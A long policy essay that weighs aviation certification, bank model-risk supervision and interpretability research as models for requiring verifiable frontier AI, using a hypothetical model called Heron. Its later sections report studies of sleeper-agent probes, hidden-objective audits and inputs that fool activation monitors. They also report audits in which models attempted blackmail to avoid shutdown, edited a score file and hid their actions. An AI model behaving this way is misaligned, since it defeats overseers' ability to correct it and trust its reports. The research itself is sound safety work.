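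The FAA has agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to certify one small neural network, a level D function that suggests cruising altitudes and leaves the pilot to decide whether to follow them. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) cites work that adapted conventional assurance to networks up to level C, including one that classifies runway signs. The researchers could also check their own collision-avoidance network at every point on a grid of inputs. Other industries are writing standards too. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026) lists a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, and a draft on AI and functional safety, ISO 22440.

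### How far the comparison reaches

Aviation regulation supports part of the case for requiring verifiability. Regulators require developers to produce the evidence, and they have found a way to allow a poorly understood technology to be used for minor functions without letting it control the aircraft.

But they regulate software with a narrow purpose. The requirement for the spoilers can be written in one sentence, but nobody can write down what Heron should do in every conversation. Assigning Heron a severity level is just as hard. It might be level D when it suggests an altitude, but level A if it controlled the aircraft. If a regulator classified Heron by its worst possible use, Heron would fall under level A, for which there is no agreed guidance on neural networks. If the regulator assessed each use separately, it could miss dangers that arise before any customer has the model, such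 as the model escaping during testing.

Aviation software also changes slowly, and any update to a certified model has to go through a documented process, whereas frontier developers often replace their models within months. Rejecting a neural network also usually has fewer drawbacks in aviation, because older software can often do the same job. Conventional software can calculate a cruising altitude, for example, but it can't do everything Heron does.

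*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned summary of EASA's June draft, reports that the draft places artificial general intelligence outside what regulators can currently certify. It describes EASA as cautiously open to large language models, with strict limits on how critical their role can be.

Heron could still contribute to an aircraft indirectly. EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific regulators in September that an AI tool may not need approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Heron could therefore write the spoiler code in SPARK, and engineers could trace, test and prove that code before the aircraft flies, as they would a human programmer's, without understanding Heron. But a pilot who asks Heron for advice during a landing has no time to verify the answer.

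## How bank supervisors treat models that are hard to explain

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and how much capital to hold against it, and some of these models are now too complex for anyone to follow from input to output. Bank supervisors have wanted someone other than a model's builder to check that the model makes sense, and to have enough standing to get it changed. They have never asked for the line-by-line tracing that aviation regulators expect.

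### The 2011 guidance

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or misused. Bankers know it by the Fed's label, SR 11-7. It guided American banks for 15 years.

A bank that followed it would examine each model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design, assumptions and data make sense for the purpose. This is fairly easy with a traditional scorecard. If the scorecard takes off 30 points for a missed payment, a validator can ask why it is 30 and check the data behind it. Many lenders have since tried gradient boosting, which adds up the results of hundreds of small decision trees. A missed payment may then affect the score in many of those trees, by an amount that depends on everything else about the applicant. The validator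 can read every tree but has no single number to check for the effect of a missed payment.

The bank would also carry out outcomes analysis, which compares predictions with what happened. If a model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 5% chance of default, about 500 should default, and if defaults are independent, the count will rarely differ from 500 by more than about 45. If 650 default, either the model is wrong or something like a recession has hit many borrowers at once. This check works on any model, however opaque. But loans can take a year or more to go bad, and the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

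Both checks rely on "effective challenge", critical review by people who can find a model's flaws and get them fixed. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) says that under the 2011 guidance, effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus is tied to the launch has the wrong incentives, and one whose reports go unread has no influence. Opacity mostly undermines competence, because even an expert may not know what to object to.

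SR 11-7 came before most machine-learning credit models, so the OCC later had to explain how it applied to them. Mayer Brown's *Supervisory Expectations For Artificial Intelligence Outlined By US OCC* (2022) describes testimony to Congress by Kevin Greenfield, a senior OCC official. He warned that if a bank's staff can't explain an AI system, the bank may be unable to apply model risk management to it.

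The OCC's 2021 handbook for examiners was more practical. IBM's *モデル・リスク管理に対するOCCの期待の進化* summarises it as saying that banks should consider explainability when they rate a model's risk, and should set standards for documenting the idea behind an AI method. Even simple methods can need explaining. For example, an algorithm that groups similar customers by distance can give opposite results depending on the scale of the data. With income in dollars, a 25-year-old who earns $50,000 is closer to a 65-year-old on the same salary (a distance of 40) than to another 25-year-old who earns $50,100 (a distance of 100). With income in thousands of dollars, the second distance shrinks to 0.1, so the two 25-year-olds are closer.

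### How banks changed their models

Some banks built models that validators could interpret. Agus Sudjianto, who ran model risk management at Wells Fargo, and Aijun Zhang argued for this in *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (2021). They preferred to constrain models from the start, for example by using fewer inputs or adding up separate effects, rather than explain a black box afterwards.

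One popular constraint is monotonicity. For example, a lender can require that predicted risk never falls when missed payments rise and everything else stays the same. As the software grows each tree, it rejects any split that would break this rule, so the property holds for every possible applicant. This is an easy way to get the kind of guarantee that formal verification is meant to provide, but it covers only one property, and the rest of the model may still be just as hard to follow.

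Other banks kept making decisions with their old, simple model and ran a complex one beside it as a challenger. When the two give different results for an applicant, staff can look for the reason, and if they find a real pattern, they can add it to the simple model by hand.

A third group used the complex model and relied on post-hoc explanations. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 81% of the British financial firms that used AI also used some explainability method. Yet 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because many models came from outside suppliers, while 34% said they understood it completely.

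The gains in accuracy over older methods can be valuable. Andrés Alonso and José Manuel Carbó of the Bank of Spain estimated in 2021 that switching from a form of logistic regression, the usual method behind a scorecard, to gradient boosting could cut a bank's capital requirement by 12.4% to 17%. The online lender Upstart reported that its machine-learning model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, at average interest rates 16% lower. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published those figures in 2019, but they came from Upstart's own tests.

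Complexity that people can't follow seems to add much less. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest for explainable models, using data on about 10,000 applicants for home-equity credit. Chen, Lin, Rudin and colleagues entered a model that adds up a few readable sub-scores, and it was about as accurate as the black-box models they compared it with. Credit data suit this approach because each column already means something, such as a balance or a count of late payments. Heron's input is raw text, and nobody has a list of the meaningful variables in it.

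### Reasons for refusing credit

Model risk guidance mainly protects the bank, while the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, protect the applicant. A lender that turns someone down must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. "You failed to reach our minimum score" isn't specific enough. But under the official commentary, the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. Lenders can therefore meet this duty without understanding much of a model, provided that the reasons they give are the true ones.

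In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that a lender can't use a complex algorithm if that means it can't give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. A footnote said that lenders relying on post-hoc explanations must be able to validate them, which may not be possible with less interpretable models. On that reading, a model can be too opaque to use lawfully for lending, which is about as close as a US financial regulator has come to requiring interpretability. The 2023 circular, which dealt with naming the specific spending behaviour behind a refusal, added that lenders can't just choose the closest reason on a sample form.

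The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. RiskTemplate's *AI Explainability Documentation* (April 2026), a compliance blog post, treats the 2023 circular as still in force. A blog post isn't enough to establish that, but the circular's status makes little difference because circulars only interpret the law. The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and the regulation.

#### A worked example

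Lenders often use Shapley values to find the reasons for a model's prediction. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. In lending, they measure how much each fact about an applicant contributes to the gap between her predicted risk and a baseline.

Suppose a bank refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 15%. The average applicant's risk is 10%. One applicant has a low income and uses most of her credit card limit, and the model puts her risk at 40%. If the bank tells the model only her income, the estimate is 16%, and if it tells the model only her card use, the estimate is 22%. (The model needs both inputs, so the software fills in the missing one with values from other applicants and averages the results.)

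The two facts together add 30 points, but how much each one adds depends on which comes first.

| Order | Points added by income | Points added by card use |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 16 − 10 = 6 | 40 − 16 = 24 |
| Card use first | 40 − 22 = 18 | 22 − 10 = 12 |
| Average | 12 | 18 |

The averages are the Shapley values. They add up to exactly 30, and the bank would list card use as the main reason. With n facts, the value of fact i is

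φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where v(S) is the estimate when the model knows only the facts in the set S, and the sum runs over every set that leaves out i. Twenty facts make more than a million sets, so the software usually takes shortcuts. Decision trees allow a fast exact method.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the comparison group. Regulation B's commentary lets lenders who use scorecards compare a refused applicant either with all applicants or with those who only just passed. Suppose the bank switches to the second group, whose average risk is 14%. The applicant's card use now stands out less, because people in this group also use their cards heavily. The estimate might be 28% with her income alone and 20% with her card use alone. Income then accounts for 17 points and card use for 9, so income becomes the main reason for the refusal,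 even though the model, the applicant and the decision haven't changed.

A true reason may not help the applicant much either. In the original example, if she cut her card use to a typical level, her risk would fall to about 16%, and the bank would still refuse her.

#### How reliable the explanations are

FinRegLab, a nonprofit research group, worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford on one of the most thorough public tests of explanation tools, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, first published in 2022. They tested products from seven companies, along with open-source methods, on consumer lending models. One test was whether the features a tool identified actually affected the model's prediction. Some tools passed reliably, but quality varied, and none was best at every task a lender has. The results also depended on how carefully people set up the tool and interpreted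 its output. A rule requiring lenders to use an explanation tool would therefore achieve little unless it also required them to test the tool.

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 said they had run into methods that gave conflicting explanations of the same model. They had no accepted way to decide between the explanations, so they tended to choose by habit or personal preference. A lender can also deliberately manipulate an explanation to get the answer it wants.

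### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Fed, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. The Fed calls the new version SR 26-2, and the OCC issued it with Bulletin 2026-13.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps conceptual soundness in a looser form. The agencies accept that studying a model's theory suits only some models, and that for others "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. A bank with a boosted-tree model could produce Shapley values for its validators, or it could show that the model's results are in line with those of other models, which doesn't require anyone to understand the model.

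The agencies also relaxed the validation process. They say a validation should be judged by its rigour and effectiveness, regardless of whom the validators report to, which Orrick calls a notable shift from the earlier emphasis on independence. Banks should still generally validate a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent business need can use it sooner if it takes precautions, such as limiting how staff use the model.

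The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) is guidance and is not enforceable. It states that supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, and that they expect it to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. Supervisors can still act if poor control of models leads a bank to break the law or run itself unsafely.

The agencies left generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions with some independence) out of the guidance because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank therefore had guidance on validating a boosted-tree model, but not on validating Heron, which is far harder to understand. For Heron, it had to rely on its general risk management. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticized the guidance for leaving bankers to resolve the hardest questions themselves.

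The omission is defensible, because a strict test of conceptual soundness would probably have kept Heron out of banks. The agencies also knew about the gap. They promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, and Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026) reports that the OCC listed lack of explainability among the challenges of advanced AI in its spring review of risks.

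### The OCC's framework for generative and agentic AI

On 4 November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*. Since an executive order that autumn, the federal government has used "super intelligence" to mean AI, including ordinary chatbots. The bulletin is for bank examiners and creates no new duties for banks.

The OCC's main principle is that controls should get stricter as the consequences of failure get worse, with technical sophistication mattering much less. In its example, a simple rule-following agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. An interpretability mandate would instead treat the advanced model's opacity as a problem however people used it.

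Explainability is one of several factors in determining how risky a use of a model is. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) defines it as whether someone can trace an output to a rationale good enough to meet legal duties such as credit-refusal notices. The OCC puts real-time credit decisions in the top tier of risk and AI-assisted underwriting in the tier below. A low explainability score can lead to stricter controls, but it doesn't rule out the use.

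Those controls mostly limit the risks of using a model that nobody fully understands. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* lists narrow permissions, limits on how fast an agent can act, kill switches, tested fallbacks and adversarial testing. Banks might also keep enough records to reconstruct what a system did. Such records would show that Heron read a payslip, called a credit bureau and recommended refusal, but not why it made that recommendation.

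The OCC also expects human oversight to be real, which requires reviewers with the time, knowledge and authority to reject a decision. An employee who has to approve 1,000 of Heron's decisions in an eight-hour day has less than 29 seconds for each, so her approval means very little.

Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that a single validation may not be enough for a system whose behaviour changes with a new prompt or a supplier's update. But Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) calls the framework's language largely permissive, since it often lists what a bank "may" document or "could" consider.

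Supervisors' questions to banks show the same priorities. In October, Reuters reported that the three US agencies were asking banks what limits they place on AI agents, whether they can audit the agents' decisions, and how they would shut the agents down (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, Khaleej Times, 2026).

This approach is weakest for credit refusals. If Heron only reads payslips and passes the income to a scorecard, the bank can take its reasons from the scorecard, and staff can check the income. If Heron makes the decision itself, the bank must still give the applicant the true reasons. The explanation Heron generates may not reflect how it reached the decision, and a kill switch doesn't help with that. The bank could instead have a loan officer decide and state her reasons, but it would lose much of the saving from using Heron.

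Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argues in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) that the OCC's framework does not address fair-lending risks when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons. This is slightly overstated, because the OCC mentions refusal notices and says that banks' legal obligations haven't changed. But applicants can rarely tell when the reason they are given is false, and the framework gives examiners no firm standard for detecting false reasons.

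### Supervisors abroad

The Bank of England's SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, is closer to the older American approach. It covers banks that have permission to calculate capital with their own models. A bank can count poor interpretability as part of a model's complexity, which raises the model's risk rating and therefore the scrutiny it gets. If doubts remain, the bank can restrict the model's use or adjust its results.

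Canada's Guideline E-23 takes effect in May 2027 and applies to insurers as well as banks. Unlike the American agencies in April, Canada's supervisor put AI under the same guideline as other models, and its expectations rise with the risk.

The European Central Bank is stricter, at least about the models banks develop to calculate the capital they must hold. A bank needs its supervisor's permission before it uses its own model for this. In July 2025 the ECB added machine learning to its guide to internal models, and said that machine-learning models must be adequately explainable and perform well enough to justify their complexity. Europe therefore already makes explainability a condition of licensing these models. A refusal does limited harm because the bank can go back to a simpler model or use the regulators' standard formula, whereas Heron's developer would have no standard formula to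 use.

Even so, some experts on bank supervision think explainability rules are too rigid. In *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues note that explanation methods can be inaccurate and unstable. They suggest letting banks use a less explainable model if it performs much better, but only with safeguards such as human oversight and close monitoring. For models used to calculate capital requirements, they suggest limiting complex ones to certain kinds of lending or setting a floor under the results. A floor limits the damage from a bad model even if nobody understands the model. The international Basel rules already have one, at 72.5% of what the standard formulas give. If the formulas call for €100 million of capital, a bank's own models can't bring the requirement below €72.5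 million.

### Whether supervision kept complex models out

Supervision of hard-to-explain models has had different results in different parts of banking. Banks mostly kept complex methods out of their capital models, and the European Banking Authority reported in 2021 that they made only limited use of machine learning there. In consumer lending, banks adopted complex methods, often after redesigning them with constraints or readable parts. For generative AI, US supervisors have largely stopped asking banks to understand the model and instead accept limits on what it can do.

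It is hard to say how much of this was due to supervisors. A bank that lends badly loses its own money, so it has reason to distrust a model it can't follow. Refusal notices also pushed lenders towards readable models. Large companies default so rarely that some capital models may have had little data for machine learning to use. Orrick describes the April 2026 guidance as part of a broader effort to make supervision less prescriptive, so the looser rules aren't good evidence that explanations turned out to be unnecessary.

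The experience with lending still offers some support for an interpretability rule. The pressure to explain decisions gave banks and researchers a reason to look for readable models, and they found some that performed nearly as well as opaque ones. But those models used a few hundred labelled columns of data to predict only whether a borrower would repay. Supervisors had no readable substitute for Heron, and they settled for containment.

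Containment is a reasonable choice for a bank because most of a bank's mistakes are small, show up in the accounts and can be put right with money. It depends on the agent staying within its permissions and on someone noticing when it doesn't. A model that can deceive its overseers may exceed its permissions unnoticed, so containment, which banks use in place of understanding the model, is least reliable against the danger that most worries supporters of a frontier mandate.

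## What can be learned by examining a model's internals

An examiner who suspects that Heron might deceive its overseers needs evidence that doesn't depend on how it behaves when watched. The obvious place to look is its activations, the lists of thousands of numbers that each layer produces for every token (a word or part of a word) Heron reads or writes. Anyone who has the weights can record these numbers exactly, but finding out what they mean is hard.

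### Probes

A probe is the cheapest method. Suppose an auditor collects 1,000 passages in which Heron lies and 1,000 in which it is honest, and records the activations at one layer for each. A standard statistical program then finds a weight for every number in the list, so that the score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

is high for the lies and low for the honest passages. Here the x's are the activations, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. The auditor picks a cutoff and counts the probe's mistakes on new passages.

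Probes can be very accurate at detecting misbehavior in models with planted faults. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers studied models that colleagues had trained to misbehave when given a trigger. They built a probe from little more than the difference between a model's activations when it answered "yes" and "no" to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe scored above 0.99 at detecting when the model was about to misbehave, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers warned that the training that planted the fault might also have made it unusually easy to detect.

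Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, tried a harder version on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. When they set the cutoff so that the probe wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chats, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in their tests. They still didn't think this was enough for a robust defence. If Heron has a million conversations a day and deceives someone in 100 of them, the probe would flag nearly all of the 100, along with about 10,000 innocent ones. Staff would have to read about 100 flagged conversations to find each deception.

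A probe can detect only what someone has thought to look for and can supply examples of. Even when it works, it may detect information that is present in the network but does not affect the model's behaviour.

### Sparse autoencoders and what they leave out

With a sparse autoencoder, the auditor doesn't have to choose the concepts in advance. The autoencoder is a second, smaller network. It converts the activations x into a much longer list of features f, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from that list. Training minimises

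|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … )

where x̂ is the rebuilt version. The first term is the reconstruction loss, which measures how much the features fail to capture. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets how heavily. A larger λ gives shorter lists, which are easier to read but leave out more. People, or another AI model, then label each feature by looking at the passages that activate it most.

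Auditors usually report reconstruction loss as a share of the total variation in the activations. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the study behind Amodei's figure of 30 million features, reported that its autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variation at one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, leaving up to 35% unexplained. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder never activated on a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million that did.

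To make the loss easier to interpret, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI ran GPT-4 with activations rebuilt by a 16-million-feature autoencoder in place of the real ones (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024). GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The autoencoder had evidently lost a good deal of what GPT-4 had learned.

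The features also depend on the autoencoder's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same layer of the same model with the same data, changing only these weights, and found that just 30% of the features matched. Two auditors could therefore give a regulator mostly different lists of Heron's features without either having made a mistake.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team became disillusioned with autoencoders in March 2025, after finding that ordinary probes were better than autoencoder features at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The team moved much of its effort elsewhere. Orgad and colleagues cite similar evidence that prompting and further training are often better than interpretability methods at changing a model's behaviour. They recommend comparing every interpretability tool with simple alternatives like these, and a regulator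 could reasonably insist on the same comparison.

### Circuit tracing

Features alone don't show how a model gets from a question to an answer. The Dallas example comes from circuit tracing, a method Anthropic's researchers published in March 2025 to work out these steps. They first train a replacement for part of the network. The replacement does roughly the same job but consists of readable features. They then run a single prompt through it and calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later one. Most contributions are tiny, so the researchers discard those and draw the rest as a diagram from the prompt to the answer.

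One diagram showed how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some features estimated the rough size of the total, while others calculated that its last digit was 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Combining these results gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. An auditor who relied on that explanation would have been wrong about how the model did even this simple sum.

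The method often fails, though. In a small research model, the replacement picked the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts. To make the replacement match the original on a particular prompt, the researchers add error terms for whatever the features miss, and nobody knows what those terms represent. The method also takes as given which earlier words the model attends to, so it can't explain a decision that depends mainly on that. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports that the diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. Even in those cases, a diagram captured only some of the computation. Reading one took several hours for a prompt of a few dozen words, while Heron's customers might send it millions of longer prompts a day.

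### Changing activations to test a cause

All of these methods can produce convincing but false explanations. The best check is an intervention test like the one in the Dallas case.

The largest recent set of such experiments comes from Anthropic. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens, which turns activations into a list of words. They ask how a tiny nudge to the activations h at one layer would change the network's final layer, now or at any later token. That relationship is a table of slopes, known in calculus as a Jacobian. They average the table over 1,000 varied prompts to get a matrix J, then calculate

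word scores = W × J × h

where W is the model's own table for turning its final layer into words. (They also rescale the numbers before applying W.) The top words are those that the activations make the model more likely to say at some point, even if it never says them here. The averaging matters because it removes effects that are peculiar to one prompt.

The researchers can then edit what they read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes asking Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appears in the lens partway through, although it is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swap the strengths of "spider" and "ant" and change nothing else, Claude answers 6 instead of 8. In another test, they replaced "France" with "China" in the model's internals for four questions, and its answers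 about the capital, language, continent and currency changed to match.

In a larger experiment, researchers measured how much of a concept's representation affects what the model says. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split each concept's representation into the part the lens can read, which made up 6% to 7% of the variation, and the rest. Swapping the readable part for that of a new concept put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

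This result is encouraging for the lens but counts against reconstruction loss as a legal standard, because a very small part of the network's activity can largely determine what the model says. If a statute required an autoencoder to explain 90% of Heron's activations, the missing 10% could contain what the regulator was looking for.

Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, contributed to the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic invited. He and two junior researchers reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using just 25 short prompts to build the lens. He is persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the lens reads part of it, but he expects the lens to miss things and produce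 many false positives.

The lens can only identify concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" (hidden instructions meant to hijack a model) shows up as two separate words. It also lists concepts without showing how they relate, so "user", "lie" and "detect" could describe a model planning a lie or detecting someone else's. At some positions, the top words make no sense.

### Blind audits

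Auditors need to know whether these tools reveal problems they haven't been told about. The red-team exercise that Amodei described tested this. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed biases in the program that graded its answers. For example, the model had learned that the grader gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. It had also learned to hide this objective from users.

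Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three succeeded, with the help of sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to trick the model into revealing the problem. The fourth could only chat with the model, and it failed. This is good evidence for giving auditors more access, but much weaker evidence for interpretability, because the training data included documents describing the biases, and a team could do well by reading them. The fourth team's failure might also have been bad luck, since it was the only team denied access.

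Gurnee and colleagues later tried their lens on the same model. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words as the model began its answers, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word ever appeared in a version without the hidden objective. An older, simpler lens found neither word in the model with the hidden objective. Nanda was "very impressed", since the original problem had taken many researchers a while to solve.

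But he doubts how far this carries over to ordinary models. Training a fault into a model may make the subject of that training unusually prominent in its internals, so the fault would be far easier to spot than one that arose by accident. Another of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments gives some reason for this worry. They examined a model that Anthropic had taught to cheat on coding tasks, first by training it on documents about cheating and then by rewarding it for solving tasks, which it often did by cheating. After the model had been trained only on the documents, the lens already showed many words like "fake" and "secretly" on ordinary coding requests. The lens may partly have been detecting what the model had recently been trained on. If so, it could make a model trained on a lot of safety research appear to be misbehaving when it isn't.

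### Audits before a release

Anthropic has used internal evidence in its release reviews since at least September 2025. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, its researchers suppressed features linked to fake or suspicious content to make the model less likely to recognise that it was being tested. Misbehaviour rose in some cases, but the company still judged the model at least as well aligned as its predecessors. This gave some support for the release, because it showed that most of the good behaviour didn't depend on the model recognising the test.

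Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, which by the rule of three puts the rate below about 1.7%. The researchers then removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words from the model's activations. After that, the model said it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%).

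Nanda suspects that part of this effect is trivial, because the edit may simply stop the model from writing certain words, and what it has already written affects what it does next. That can't easily explain the whole effect. In about 52 runs of the original experiment, the model didn't mention a test. At a rate of 7%, roughly four of those runs should have included blackmail, but none did. Either way, the result a regulator would have seen without the edit, 0 in 180, was too reassuring.

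Internal evidence can also clear a model of a suspected motive. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.5, the model searched the web for news about interpretability, and the auditor supplied invented results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and made up good news. A reader of the transcript might conclude that it was protecting Anthropic. But the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" as the model read the results, which suggests that it took them for an attack. Inventing news was still wrong, but a developer would fix that differently than a tendency to protect Anthropic. Nanda said he wouldn't have thought of this explanation, and he sees suggesting explanations as the lens's main use.

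The lens adds less when the transcript already shows the problem. In an audit before Claude Opus 4.6's release in February 2026, Anthropic asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. "Manipulation" appeared in the lens as the model typed the false numbers. An auditor could see the edit in the log, so the lens mainly provided evidence that the edit wasn't an innocent mistake. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview similarly reported that features linked to concealment were active when early versions of the model hid what they had done.

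In these cases, readings of the model's internals helped the company's staff interpret behaviour they had already seen or provoked. The company did not treat a clean reading as sufficient grounds for release in any of them. A regulator could ask for this kind of evidence now, provided it didn't expect a pass-or-fail result.

### Showing that nothing is there

The rule invented for Heron requires evidence that the model has no mechanism for deceiving its overseers. This is much harder than finding such a mechanism, which takes one good experiment. The developer would have to account for everything in the network that could matter, and every current method leaves part of it unexplained.

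Gurnee and colleagues say they don't consider monitoring with the lens sufficient. They found that well-practised skills can bypass the part of the network the lens reads. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French" there, Claude said that a Spanish passage was in French but continued it in perfect Spanish. If training rewarded deception often enough, it might become just as automatic, and the lens would then not detect it.

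*Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) cites research suggesting that several different mechanisms can explain the same behaviour equally well. A developer could then present the most innocent explanation. The paper warns that "explanation theater", a compelling story that fails under scrutiny, could give auditors false confidence in a model.

A model's activations can also mislead a monitor that works well under normal conditions. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024) tested inputs designed to make a model give harmful answers while its activations looked harmless. The inputs often reduced the detection rate of probes from 100% to zero, while still producing harmful answers about 90% of the time. The researchers had full access to the model when they designed these inputs. But a developer that kept retraining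 Heron until it passed the regulator's probe would similarly push its activations toward looking harmless, perhaps without meaning to.

A clean audit is still worth something, and a little arithmetic shows how much. Suppose an examiner thinks there is a 10% chance that Heron has a hidden objective. The audit catches three hidden objectives in four, and raises a false alarm on one clean model in ten. If it finds nothing, the probability falls to

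(0.1 × 0.25) / (0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 3%

If the audit catches 75% of planted faults but 30% of natural ones, the probability falls only to about 8%. This estimate depends mostly on the detection rate for natural faults, which nobody has measured.

To bring the probability down to 1 in 100,000, the audit could miss no more than about 1 hidden objective in 12,300. By the rule of three, the auditors would have to find about 37,000 planted faults in a row to demonstrate that, and the result would apply only to planted faults. Orgad and colleagues describe the problem as largely unsolved, which if anything understates the difficulty.

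### The dispute over relying on interpretability

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott made the broadest case against this research in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argued that a large model may be too complex to reduce to an explanation a person could follow. They compared the problem to forecasting the weather, which nobody does by tracking molecules. They also pointed to years of work with few practical results. DeepMind researchers spent months studying how the large model Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, and their partial explanation broke down when the question format changed. Hendrycks and Hiscott preferred to study representations spread across the whole network instead of tracing each circuit.

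Their objection is strong against a law requiring a full account of Heron's circuits. It is weaker against tools like the Jacobian lens, which also detects broad patterns without explaining how the model computed them. That tool costs little to run, works on commercial models and has produced findings the researchers didn't expect, so the complaint about practical results has weakened somewhat since 2025.

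Nanda's objection, in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), was narrower and has held up better. He accepted that behavioural tests can't rule out a deceptive model, but denied that this means interpretability can, and recommended it as one of several layers of defence. In his 2026 commentary he is more positive about the tools but reaches much the same conclusion. He plans to use the lens when auditing Google's Gemini models, and expects it to be moderately useful. If it showed that a model had silently recognised a test, he would become moderately more confident that the model had done so. He thinks the lens is better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them, and says that basically no existing technique reliably flags everything important.

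On the other side, Orgad and colleagues argue that alignment "cannot be fully established without interpretability", because it concerns what a model is trying to achieve, which can't be determined from behaviour alone. Sengupta and colleagues go further and want developers to design models for inspection from the start, with permanent records that would let an auditor trace a decision to particular circuits. They imagine insurers and corporate buyers, as well as regulators, demanding this evidence. But they admit that the methods need a lot of expert labour and don't yet scale to frontier models.

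These positions conflict less than they seem to, because interpretability may be necessary but not sufficient for ruling out deception. If so, nobody can currently rule out deception.

A law could still require developers to examine their models' internals, give outside auditors the access to do the same, and report what they find. Alarming findings that hold up in an intervention test could justify delaying a release, while a clean result would be only weak evidence of safety. The main drawback is false alarms. If "secretly" appears in Heron's activations while it writes a spy novel, someone has to work out that this is harmless, and an agency under political pressure might act before that happens.

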